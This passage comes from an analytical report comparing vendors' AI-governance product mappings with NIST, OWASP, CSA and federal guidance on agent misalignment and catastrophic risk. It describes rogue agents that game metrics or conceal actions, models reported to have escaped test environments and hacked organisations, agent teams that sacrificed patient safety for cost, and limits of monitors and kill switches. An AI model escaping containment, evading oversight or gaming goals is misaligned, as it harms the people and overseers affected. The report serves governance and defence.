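Two of the "full" labels are wrong when checked against NIST's outcomes. Data443 describes Measure 2.11 as readiness for incidents, but NIST's outcome is about fairness, which a log doesn't evaluate. Data443 also shortens Manage 1.1 to "risks prioritized", much as the FSI Agent Governance Framework did, which leaves out the decision on whether to go ahead with developing or deploying the system. Vaikora's scores could inform that decision, but they come from requests to a system that is already running.

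Data443 is more careful elsewhere. It labels its coverage of Govern 2.1 as partial because the customer has to write the documentation, and it warns that the crosswalk is not a certification and does not replace impact assessments or an inventory.

It also gives the product full marks for privacy, partly because Vaikora's log leaves out the content of requests. This is good for the people whose data the agent handles, but it makes misbehaviour harder to investigate. An investigator could see the type of action the agent took, which AI provider handled it and how risky the software rated it, but not what the agent wrote. If an agent closed complaints without solving them, what it wrote would be the main evidence.

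Google Cloud's list and Data443's product compare as follows on the eight risks. "Yes" means that a relevant control exists, not that it works.

| Risk | Google Cloud's list | Data443's product |
|---|---|---|
| Excess permissions | In notebooks only | Yes |
| Stolen credentials | Barely | Partly, through single sign-on and behaviour checks |
| Injected instructions | Yes | Yes |
| Missing logs | Yes | Yes |
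| Wrong aim | No | Only if the agent's behaviour changes |
| Quietly poor work | No | No |
| Failures among several agents | No | Only if one agent's behaviour changes |
| Harm to outsiders | Blocks internet access from some notebooks | Only if a policy blocks the action |

### OWASP's ten risks and the vendors' answers

OWASP, the software security non-profit, released a list of ten risks for AI agents in December 2025. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) links each risk to something that has already happened.

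| OWASP's risk | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | Hidden instructions redirect the agent |
| Tool misuse | The agent uses a legitimate tool harmfully |
| Identity and privilege abuse | The agent acts beyond its proper access |
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | Someone tampers with a tool or component that the agent loads |
| Unexpected code execution | The agent runs harmful code |
| Memory and context poisoning | False information distorts the agent's later behaviour |
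| Insecure communication between agents | Fake messages misdirect other agents |
| Cascading failures | One error spreads through connected systems |
| Human-agent trust exploitation | A convincing explanation leads someone to approve a harmful action |
| Rogue agents | The agent pursues its own course or conceals what it does |

Most of these are security problems, but the list covers more than many product mappings do. Cascading failures, misplaced trust and rogue agents can all occur without an attacker. Sotiropoulos and colleagues explicitly include misalignment, in which an agent pursues aims its operator did not intend.

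The next day, Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* (2025) claimed coverage of all ten risks. It gave details for four: tool misuse, privilege abuse, supply chains and poisoned memory. Security companies already knew how to sell products for these kinds of problems.

A longer guide, Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide*, covers all ten risks and separates general advice from what the company's product does. The advice often covers more than the product does. For misplaced trust, Palo Alto Networks advises customers not to approve high-impact actions based on a single agent's response. The product filters manipulative instructions, helps prevent data leaks and malicious code, and limits the agent's privileges. These features are unlikely to stop an agent that nobody has attacked from giving a polished but mistaken reason for cancelling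 a contract.

To address rogue agents, Palo Alto Networks says that the product monitors an agent's "intent". The specific functions it describes detect malicious code and contact with malicious servers, control data, and limit privileges. These functions would suit an agent that behaves like a computer virus. The retailer's agent would pass these checks because it contacts no malicious server when it closes a complaint.

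Other vendors also answer misalignment mainly with containment. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10* describes agents that game their operators' metrics, and offers verified identities, trust scores and emergency shutdown. Across all ten risks, Fidelis Security prioritizes tight permissions and limits on how far a bad decision can spread before a person notices. Vendors have therefore adopted every risk name on OWASP's list, but they have done more to limit the damage from a misaligned agent than to detect misalignment.

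### Guidance from the Cloud Security Alliance and NIST

The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix, the catalogue behind its supplier questionnaire, now has detailed instructions for auditors. The alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)* (2026) tells them to check that a system's input filters are active. They should also check that the provider regularly tests for "excessive agency", meaning outputs that lead other agents or users to act unsafely, and uses the results to make improvements.

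Vendors sell many filters, and some sell testing. It is harder to tell from a product's settings whether a company changed anything after poor test results, so the auditor has to compare those results with what the company did next.

NIST is writing overlays that adapt its general catalogue of security controls to AI agents. Campus Technology's *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (2025) reported plans to cover both single agents and groups of agents, with a focus on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data. These are the traditional aims of computer security, but the retailer's agent could meet all three and still not help anyone.

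In November 2026, NIST (2026) also released a draft classification of attacks on agents and ways to reduce them, open for comment until 18 December. Like the Cyber AI Profile, the draft covers security, so tables that map products to it will also cover security.

People have begun to map products to this work before NIST finishes it. In *The NIST AI Agent Standards Initiative*, Vaughan (2026) compared OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI with the overlays in June, while NIST was still drafting them. Vaughan looked for gaps as well as matches, which could help engineers prepare. But NIST may change the text, and readers could keep using a table based on an old draft.

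### The October 2026 practices

In October 2026, US agencies dealt more directly with AI systems that misbehave without an attacker's involvement. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), sets out ten voluntary practices. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test very capable agents, but the agencies note that companies deploying such agents may also find them useful.

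The practices cover incidents in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that break its operator's limits. The agencies do not treat an agent following an attacker's injected instruction as the primary cause of such an incident. This emphasises the part of the problem that commercial products handle worst. The agencies also include incidents outside computer security, such as unauthorised payments.

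The last column below is an original assessment of what products could do.

| Stage | Practices | What a product could do |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Design technical controls; get staff and the organisation ready | Much of the technical work, little of the rest |
| Detect | Monitor for unexpected activity; test and protect the monitors | Most of the monitoring; people also have to test it |
| Respond | Keep and analyse evidence; shut down unwanted activity | Most of it, once people have decided when to shut an agent down |
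| Recover | Check and strengthen containment before restarting | Run the checks, but not judge whether to restart |
| Report | Work with those affected; notify government; inform the public | Draft and send notices |

NIST, NSA and CISA recommend giving agents only the access they need, restricting their network connections and limiting how they communicate with each other. Vendors already sell tools for much of this. The agencies also recommend drills, a way for outsiders to report harm, and partnerships with independent auditors. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the agencies want executives to be more involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, and that they caution against relying only on other AI systems to monitor agents.

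Within a month, the vendor Nozomi Networks, which monitors the computer systems that run factories and power plants, had matched its products to the practices. Its *Applying CAISSI Super Intelligence Incident Readiness Guidance to OT* maps the practices to the company's inventory, anomaly detection and visibility products, which mostly help with preparing for incidents and detecting them. In the title, the company claims only to show "where visibility fits", which is more modest than claiming to cover all ten practices.

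Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. When an outside agent attacks a company, the company has no control over that agent's permissions or logs.

### When agents broke out of tests

The agencies were responding to real incidents. Johnson reports that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies said their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations. Many of the companies' researchers thought there could have been hundreds or thousands of similar escapes.

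Products might have prevented some of these. Cybersecurity experts told CyberScoop, the news site Johnson writes for, that the test environments lacked technical controls and outside monitoring. Strict limits on network access would plausibly have stopped some agents from reaching the internet, and independent monitoring would probably have caught others sooner. Google Cloud's settings that block internet access are the right kind of control, but its 12 encryption controls would have made little difference.

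A passed check on a setting is weaker evidence of security when the agent looks for ways around the setting. NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to expect that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in their security. A dashboard that checks whether each known setting is correct does not show whether an agent could combine several small weaknesses that nobody has noticed.

Earlier detection would not always have been enough either. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) describes how people at OpenAI saw warning signs but testing continued, and OpenAI's agents later breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A monitoring product might have added another warning, but OpenAI also needed someone who understood what the warnings meant together and would stop the tests.

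Monitoring so many agents is hard without software. Chris Painter, president of the testing organisation METR, told Congress that leading AI companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor models in tests, because there is too much data for people to read. A product that picks out the few hundred most suspicious records could help a lot, provided people test what it misses.

The victims' ordinary security products could also have helped. A break-in by an agent can look much like one by a person, so a tool that spots unusual logins can detect both. A company may get some protection against other companies' agents without buying AI-specific products.

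These incidents are only indirect evidence about mapped products. They happened at companies testing their own models, sometimes before release and with reduced safeguards. A retailer that buys a finished agent has different risks, and Johnson doesn't report which commercial products the AI companies used.

### Teams of agents

Problems can also arise when every agent follows its instructions and nobody attacks the system. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of agents running the same model on tasks in which safety conflicted with a business goal. Each software team had a project manager and eight coders, all AI agents.

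In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The test included 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis.

The agents could not meet both goals, so they had to choose how much safety to give up. To catch 95 per cent of cases, the program had to treat at least 27 patients, which made the average cost at least $1,445. To stay within $1,000, it could treat no more than 14, so it would miss at least half of the cases.

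The other software task was to build a program that recommends 50 news articles, balancing views against misinformation. The table shows how many percentage points lower the teams' average safety scores were than those of single agents.

| Claude model | Sepsis | News recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 12 to 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 to 17 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | About 1 | 12 to 17 |
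| Opus 4.1 | About 5 | 12 to 17 |

The most capable model, Mythos Preview, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. So a company that tests a single agent, or a team on a single task, can't assume the result will hold for its own team of agents.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice harm and try to fix it. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 percentage points higher than teams. After the researchers accounted for those three behaviours, the difference fell to about 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. The explanation worked less well for news recommendations.

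Letting the agents use a group chat or review each other's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to have the project manager write a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole system and make one coder the safety lead, with authority to fix a problem in any part of it. This brought teams close to the single agents' safety scores with almost every model and on both software tasks. Naming a lead without the document also helped, but less consistently.

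A product that checks for permission violations and attacks would probably have missed the problem, because the agents stayed within their assigned work and nobody had tricked them. Strict permissions might even have hindered the solution, since confining each coder to its own part of the program would have kept the safety lead from repairing the other parts.

Full logs would have been more useful. The researchers had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the agents' transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the program, found harm or tried to fix it. A vendor could sell a similar service if it kept what the agents wrote, which Data443's log leaves out. A company could also measure the harm directly by counting the sepsis cases that the finished program missed, without knowing how the team worked.

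A governance platform could help with prevention by blocking approval of a team of agents until the customer has named a safety lead and attached the safety document. This simple feature would build an organisational remedy into the product, but the evidence for that remedy is still limited because the study used only Claude models and artificial tasks with deliberately conflicting goals.

### How far permissions and logs protect against misaligned agents

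Vendors can fairly reply to much of this criticism that a limit on an agent's access works whatever the reason for its behaviour. PointGuard AI gives the example of an agent that deletes a company's backups to reduce costs. If the agent has no permission to delete backups, they are safe whether an attacker hijacked it or it misunderstood its task. The October practices support this reply, because the agencies recommend tight permissions and monitored network access for agents that misbehave on their own.

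The protection is weaker when the harmful action is part of the job. Suppose the retailer limits each refund to $50, and the agent starts approving refunds for customers who aren't entitled to them. A thousand $50 refunds would cost $50,000 without breaking the limit. A daily cap would reduce the loss, but a cap low enough to prevent all serious mistakes might also stop the agent from refunding honest customers on a busy day.

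Permissions also do little to prevent harm from inaction. An agent needs no special access to ignore a safety complaint about a child's toy. Logs might show that the complaint arrived and the agent closed it, but someone would have to read the complaint to see why it mattered.

The retailer could fill much of this gap by regularly checking a random sample of closed complaints. If the agent mishandled 5 per cent of complaints, a sample of 60 would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one mishandled complaint. Software could draw the sample and a second model could review it first, but staff should check some of that model's judgements because it may make the same mistakes as the agent.

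## What mapped products cover of catastrophic risks

A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large and possibly irreversible harm, such as mass casualties or loss of human control over AI. NIST writes in its AI framework that when catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage them. This rule is unusually firm for a voluntary document, since most of the framework leaves such decisions to the organisation.

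A mapping can easily omit the stop rule because NIST put it in Part 1 of the framework, on how to think about risk, while the 72 outcomes are in Part 2. A vendor who builds a table from the outcomes can fill every row without mentioning the rule. The nearest outcome is Manage 1.1, on deciding whether a system should go ahead. But a company that finds a catastrophic risk and decides to proceed could still mark Manage 1.1 as complete, because it has made a decision.

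The Generative AI Profile directly names one catastrophic risk, which is that AI could help people with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Google Cloud's mapping lists no setting for this risk.

### What vendors match to the decision to stop

Most of the Secure Controls Framework's matches for the Govern outcomes were partial, but its matches for stopping a system look much closer. Seven of the eight outcomes from Manage 1.1 to Manage 2.4 have a control labelled "equal". The SCF Council lists seven controls for Manage 1.1.

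| What the control requires | Label | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria for deciding whether the system should go ahead | Equal | 10 |
| General assessment and authorisation controls | Subset of | 10 |
| Official authorisation before the system goes live | Intersects with | 8 |
| A record of the risks that remain | Intersects with | 8 |
| A review of test results to judge whether the system is viable | Intersects with | 5 |
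| Criteria and named people for switching a system off | Intersects with | 3 |
| A list of known deficiencies | Intersects with | 3 |

The "equal" control repeats much of NIST's wording, but it requires a company only to set criteria for the decision that NIST asks it to make. A company could write good criteria and then release a system without applying them. The control on authorisation fills part of this gap by requiring someone to approve the system before it goes live. But NIST's outcome also covers development, and staff may use a dangerous model internally for months before its release.

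In Manage 2.4, NIST asks for mechanisms that are "in place and applied" to replace or deactivate systems that do not perform as intended, and for people who understand that this is their job. The Secure Controls Framework control mapped to it as "equal", *Responsibility To Supersede, Deactivate and/or Disengage AI & Autonomous Technologies*, requires a company to define the criteria and the responsible people. A company could do both on paper and have no working way to shut the system down, so a partial match would be more accurate.

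Data443 and the FSI Agent Governance Framework leave the go-ahead decision out of Manage 1.1, and EPC Group's five sample rows don't include Manage 1.1 or 2.4. For the Manage function as a whole, EPC Group lists four Microsoft products that monitor systems, data or content and help respond to incidents. A company could use these products to detect a problem, but not to determine whether to stop.

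EPC Group also offers a "virtual Chief AI Officer" who can make that judgement. This person, typically hired for 6 to 18 months, keeps the customer's risk register and "signs off on AI risk decisions". This addresses Manage 1.1 better than any setting could. However, EPC Group earns money from setting up the customer's AI systems, so it has some interest in those systems going ahead.

Airia, which sells software for running and governing AI, sets a higher standard in its checklist for Manage 2. It calls a kill switch that exists only in a diagram "theater" and tells customers to have a shutdown procedure that doesn't depend entirely on the goodwill of the team that built the system.

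Even a working off switch stops only the deployer's own use of a model. If a hospital turns off its chatbot, the developer and its other customers keep using the model. The switch also cannot take back a weapon design that the model has already given someone.

### Why most companies would not pay for protection

Catastrophic risks have almost none of the features that make it easy to sell a tool for managing a risk. Only a few developers train models capable of causing such harm, and only they can fully inspect the training and run the most informative tests. Most of the victims would be strangers to the tool's buyer. The events are also so rare that no dashboard could show that the tool had prevented one.

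A rational buyer can spend nothing on a risk that matters greatly to everyone else. Suppose, using invented figures, that a catastrophe would cost society $1 trillion. A mid-sized company worth $500 million uses AI in a way that has a one-in-a-million chance of causing the catastrophe each year. The company can't lose more than it is worth, because it would go bankrupt. A leading developer is worth $200 billion, and its models have a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing the same catastrophe.

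| | Mid-sized company | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly loss to society | $1 million | $1 billion |
| Expected yearly loss to the company itself | $500 | $200 million |
| Value to society of halving the risk | $500,000 | $500 million |
| Value to the company of halving the risk | $250 | $100 million |

If a product that halves the mid-sized company's risk costs $50,000 a year, society gains $500,000 a year from the purchase, but the company gains only $250, so it doesn't buy. The product would pay for itself only if the yearly chance of catastrophe were 200 times higher, at one in 5,000. Stricter liability would not help, because the example already assumes that the company loses everything it has.

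The developer would pay up to $100 million to halve its risk, which may help explain why developers have safety teams when their customers mostly don't. But that is only a fifth of what the reduction is worth to society.

In reality nobody knows these probabilities, and learning them from experience would take a very long time. If 10,000 mid-sized companies like this one operated for ten years, the chance of no catastrophe would be about 90 per cent without the product and 95 per cent with it. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore be almost no evidence that the product worked, and it would be hard to tell honest vendors from dishonest ones.

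Some directors would pay anyway because they care about more than the company's losses. But a vendor can't build much of a business by selling to them, so protection against catastrophic risks has to come mostly from laws and developers' promises.

### Developers' safety frameworks and the laws behind them

The main documents on catastrophic AI risk are the safety frameworks that developers write for themselves. A typical framework names a dangerous capability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and describes how the developer will test for it. The developer promises to strengthen safeguards if a model crosses a threshold, and sometimes to pause until they are ready. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, companies promised to publish such frameworks. Twelve did so, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that six others,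 including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not yet.

These frameworks now have some legal force. The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it treats as posing systemic risks. A developer can show compliance by signing a code of practice published in July 2025 and giving the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the code's criteria. The code requires signatories to consider CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and to decide whether the risks are acceptable before going ahead. The European Commission can fine developers that break the Act up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

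California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, including when they use models internally. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, while under the EU law a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million.

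Stelling and colleagues point out that it is unclear what counts as violating a framework under SB 53. A developer can clearly break a promise to pause at a precise threshold, but it can hardly violate a statement that it "may consider" pausing. The law therefore gives developers some reason to write vaguely, although it also gives outsiders a published text to criticise.

Both laws apply to developers. An ordinary deployer, such as a hospital or retailer that uses a finished model, normally has no framework to publish, so neither law gives it much reason to buy anything.

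The University of California, Berkeley's risk-management profile for general-purpose AI is the closest thing to a version of the NIST framework for catastrophic risk. It keeps NIST's outcomes and adds guidance for developers of general-purpose models. Under Manage 1.1, it recommends go/no-go decisions at major stages of development and before release. It also advises developers to set thresholds for unacceptable risk in advance and to track important risks they cannot yet measure. A vendor that mapped its products to this profile would have to address the decision to stop, because the profile includes guidance on that decision alongside the outcome. However, the profile is voluntary and relies on the same developers to apply it.

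### How twelve frameworks scored

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0 per cent (no mention) to 100 per cent (an exemplary commitment), giving firm promises higher scores than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers did the initial scoring and two more checked it for consistency. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups.

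| Group of criteria | Median | Best company | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

The last column shows what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. The gap is largest for governance, which covers who makes decisions, who can challenge them and who checks them. These practices don't require a breakthrough in AI research, and banks routinely have both a risk executive and internal audit. But the median company scored zero for having an executive in charge of risk, and seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audit.

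The companies also scored poorly on deciding when to stop. All scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" with no stated way to measure them. It was often unclear who had the final say on a pause. The companies made almost no commitment to look for new kinds of risk, scoring 0 to 10 per cent. Most tracked two to four areas that they had chosen in advance, so developers' own documents can be narrow even without a product mapping.

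Cohere, which scored lowest overall at 8 per cent, leaves out loss of control because it considers the research on such risks immature. NIST also left speculative risks out of its Generative AI Profile. This is a reasonable way to avoid wasting effort on imaginary dangers, but it delays protection until there is evidence, and the best evidence of a catastrophic risk may come too late to prevent the harm.

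Stelling and colleagues scored companies' written promises, not what they do, so a low score doesn't prove that a company is careless. A careful developer with a short document would score badly. xAI, by contrast, promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without the usual document describing them. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21 per cent and Google DeepMind 20, but AI Lab Watch, which also considers things such as published research, gave them 5 and 20. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates that came third.

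Some of the scores are already out of date. Stelling and colleagues assessed a May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a dispute about the new version. Nathan Calvin, an advocate for AI regulation, complains that Anthropic dropped its commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't give enough assurance about the risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the change as necessary for flexibility. If Calvin is right, Anthropic, the highest-scoring company in the study, has moved further from NIST's stop rule.

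### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic also publishes risk reports arguing that its current models are safe enough. The misalignment section of its *Risk Report* (August 2026) is a chain of claims that someone has to read to judge. These include that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe unknown misalignment is very unlikely.

In an October review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a rise in risk.

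A product mapping has no good way to show such a result. A row for "risk assessed and found acceptable" would get a tick because METR agreed with the conclusion. The more important finding is that Anthropic's evidence would not reliably support the same conclusion about a more capable model.

The October review was fairly light, and Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. METR had much more access for its work on whether AI could dangerously speed up AI research. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), the reviewers again agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but they found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

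More access did not let the public see more. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe much of what was missing. Readers have to trust METR's judgement, but they know it is willing to disagree with Anthropic, because in May METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public text.

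A simple check might also have helped Anthropic. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the 186-page report, notes that Anthropic disclosed that a classifier meant to block chemical and biological misuse had an eleven-month gap it had not noticed earlier. Vendors are good at building software that checks daily whether a filter is running on all the traffic it should cover. Whether an ordinary product would have caught this gap depends on its cause, but the case shows that some protection against catastrophe is routine work that software can check.

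### Standards, evaluators and insurers

The Cloud Security Alliance is making the most direct attempt to bring catastrophic risk into controls and audits. Its AI Controls Matrix had grown to 247 control objectives by June 2026, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026), and the alliance is now writing a Catastrophic Risk Annex to extend it. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Catastrophic Risk Annex* (2026) describes planned tests, including whether an agent can bypass human approval, whether limits on its actions prevent it from gaining more power, and whether a kill switch works under pressure. The alliance also wants evidence from logs, simulated attacks and incident drills.

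These tests are much better than a diagram of a kill switch, and vendors could build products to run them. They are more useful for loss-of-control risks than for weapons risks, because showing that a company can stop an agent within a second doesn't show whether the model would explain how to spread a virus. The tests also can't show whether managers would use the kill switch if it meant losing a large customer.

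Companies can't get audited against the annex yet. Campus Technology's *Cloud Security Alliance Expands Focus on Governance and Assurance for Agentic AI* (2026) reported no specific control text in May. The alliance started the project in June, plans pilot audits with real organisations in 2027 and aims to finish the project in December 2027.

Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, is paying for the annex as independent, non-commercial research, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Catastrophic Risk Annex*. This fits the economic argument, because a vendor might have paid for the work if deployers were eager to buy protection against catastrophes. Once the annex exists, though, vendors can map products to it, and a customer could then demand an audit in a contract, which would give suppliers a commercial reason to care.

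Specialist evaluators already work with major AI developers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could act against their developers' wishes. Such assessments need access to developers' staff and unreleased models, so METR can't offer them to thousands of deployers as a subscription, but deployers could read the results before choosing a supplier.

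Insurance is a less promising source of pressure. If a policy pays at most $50 million, the insurer has little financial reason to care whether the total damage is $100 million or $1 trillion. Insurers can also exclude AI from coverage, as some have begun to do. At least one commercial standard does address catastrophic risk. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which is helping to develop the accountants' AI certification, includes guardrails against CBRN misuse in its own standard for AI agents. But a deployer usually relies on the developer's guardrails against such misuse, so much of its evidence would be a document from the developer.

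### Who should deal with catastrophic risk

Vendors can reasonably argue that enterprise tools should leave catastrophic risk to developers and governments. An insurer that uses a model to summarise claims has neither the experts nor the access to test whether the model could help design a virus. If 10,000 customers each tried, they would waste a lot of money and handle dangerous information badly. It makes more sense for the developer to test the model once, for an outside evaluator to check the work, and for governments to punish failures.

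This argument is weaker for deployers whose own work is dangerous. A power company could let an agent control its grid, and a laboratory could connect one to equipment that makes DNA. Either could contribute to a disaster even with a model that is safe enough for most offices. These deployers need tight permissions, working shutdown procedures and managers who will refuse some uses, and existing security products can help with the first two.

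Critics can reply that a "framework-aligned" label hides this division of labour. NIST's framework includes a stop rule for catastrophic risks, so a director who hears that the company's AI is aligned with the framework may assume that someone has applied the rule. EPC Group defines alignment fairly strictly, telling customers it means they can show, "subcategory by subcategory", what they decided and where the evidence is. But the stop rule isn't a subcategory, so a company could meet this definition without ever considering it.

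No published study appears to measure how many directors, customers or officials misread the label this way. The mistake would probably do little harm at the insurer, which could not have assessed the model's most dangerous abilities anyway. It would matter much more if a developer offered the label as evidence that a new model was safe, or if a government accepted it as a substitute for testing.

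On balance, vendors are right that developers should do most of the work on catastrophic risks, but the low scores and METR's doubts suggest that developers are not yet doing it well enough for everyone else to stop asking about it. With little extra work, a product mapping could show customers that this work is left to the developer. It could add a row for the stop rule, name the developer as responsible, and link to the developer's safety framework and the latest outside review. If no outside review existed, the customer would see an empty cell.

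## Other explanations for the gaps

A company may neglect a risk that no product covers for reasons unrelated to vendors. The guidance may barely mention the risk, a government may want the risk removed from it, nobody may know how to measure the risk, or only the model's developer may be able to address it. Some companies might do even less about AI risk without vendors' products.

### Uneven guidance

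The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map* uses language models to sort more than 1,000 laws, standards and other documents by the AI risks they address. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) uses this work to study 684 US federal documents from January 2020 to January 2026, including proposals that never became law. It counts how many documents mention each of 24 risks, and how many of those describe specific measures against it.

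The table below compares some of their counts with the earlier ratings of the twelve generative AI risks. The two lists of risks match only roughly, so the last column takes the closest of the twelve risks and shows how many of the four conditions for an easy sale it fully meets.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with specific measures | Sales conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security of AI systems | 332 | 73 | 4 |
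| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 | 4 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 | 0 (for weapons) |
| False or misleading information | 91 | 25 | 1 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 | 1 |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 82 | 24 | 0 |
| Toxic content | 38 | 17 | 3 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 | 1 |
| Failures among several agents | 9 | 1 | Not rated |

Security and privacy rank high in both commercial demand and federal attention, so a company that followed federal guidance might have much the same gaps as one that followed a vendor. The two measures differ for toxic content and weapons. Filters for toxic content are easy to sell, although few federal documents mention the problem, while weapons get more attention from the government than most companies would pay for.

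Hung and colleagues suggest that officials write more about risks that fit established areas of regulation, such as security and privacy. Failures among several agents are newer and technically harder, and it is often unclear who should deal with economic and social harms. The law may still cover a risk with a low count, because the collection leaves out general laws that apply to AI without mentioning it, such as most discrimination law. The MIT AI Risk Initiative also warns that its language model tends to overrate documents that contain a lot of governance language.

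The imbalance depends on who writes the documents. In an earlier review of AI risk frameworks, MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, reported that 63 per cent of the frameworks mentioned unfair discrimination, compared with 13 per cent of the federal documents. The average framework still mentioned only 34 per cent of the 23 risks the researchers looked for.

A smaller comparison looked at causes of failure instead of types of harm. *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations* (Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan, 2026) rated five frameworks, including NIST's AI framework and ISO/IEC 42001, against ten causes of AI-related security failures in government. Of the 50 ratings, 6 were full coverage, 23 partial and 21 none. All five frameworks scored "none" on employees' use of unapproved AI tools (shadow AI) and on alert fatigue, in which security staff receive more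 alarms than they can check.

Shadow AI is a problem for the theory that product gaps follow gaps in guidance. Vendors already sell tools that monitor employees' use of AI, even though the frameworks supposedly ignore that risk. But Salahuddin and colleagues may have rated the frameworks too harshly, because NIST asks for an inventory of AI systems in Govern 1.6. They relied on their own reading of the frameworks and made some mistakes. They credit NIST's AI framework with an "Explain function" that it doesn't have. They also write that none of the five frameworks addresses one cause, the lack of any department responsible for employees' AI use, although their own table says all five partially address it.

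Uneven guidance can explain why a vendor's table omits loss of control, which is missing from NIST's list of twelve risks, but not why there are blanks beside risks that NIST does name, such as the eight for which Google's mapping has no setting.

Tools may also influence guidance. *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, scores 21 laws, frameworks and company policies on 29 risks, averaging 0.64 out of 3. It argues that the people who write these documents favour risks they can already address with familiar methods, such as safety tests and disclosure. The scores are one person's judgement, but if the argument is right, a shortage of tools for some risks helped cause the shortage of guidance on them. Vendors also help write guidance, so they may be partly responsible for its gaps.

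Some guidance is less clear than vendors are about which risks its safeguards address. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) reviewed 13 documents that recommend safeguards and found that some never connect them to particular risks. Credo AI's catalogue makes those connections and includes a control for AI that pursues its own goals. A company that followed one of the vaguer documents would struggle to tell which risks it had left uncovered.

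### Changes by the US government

In July 2025, the US government's *2025 AI Action Plan* instructed NIST to revise the AI framework to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". These topics overlap with three of the twelve generative AI risks: information integrity, harmful bias and environmental impacts.

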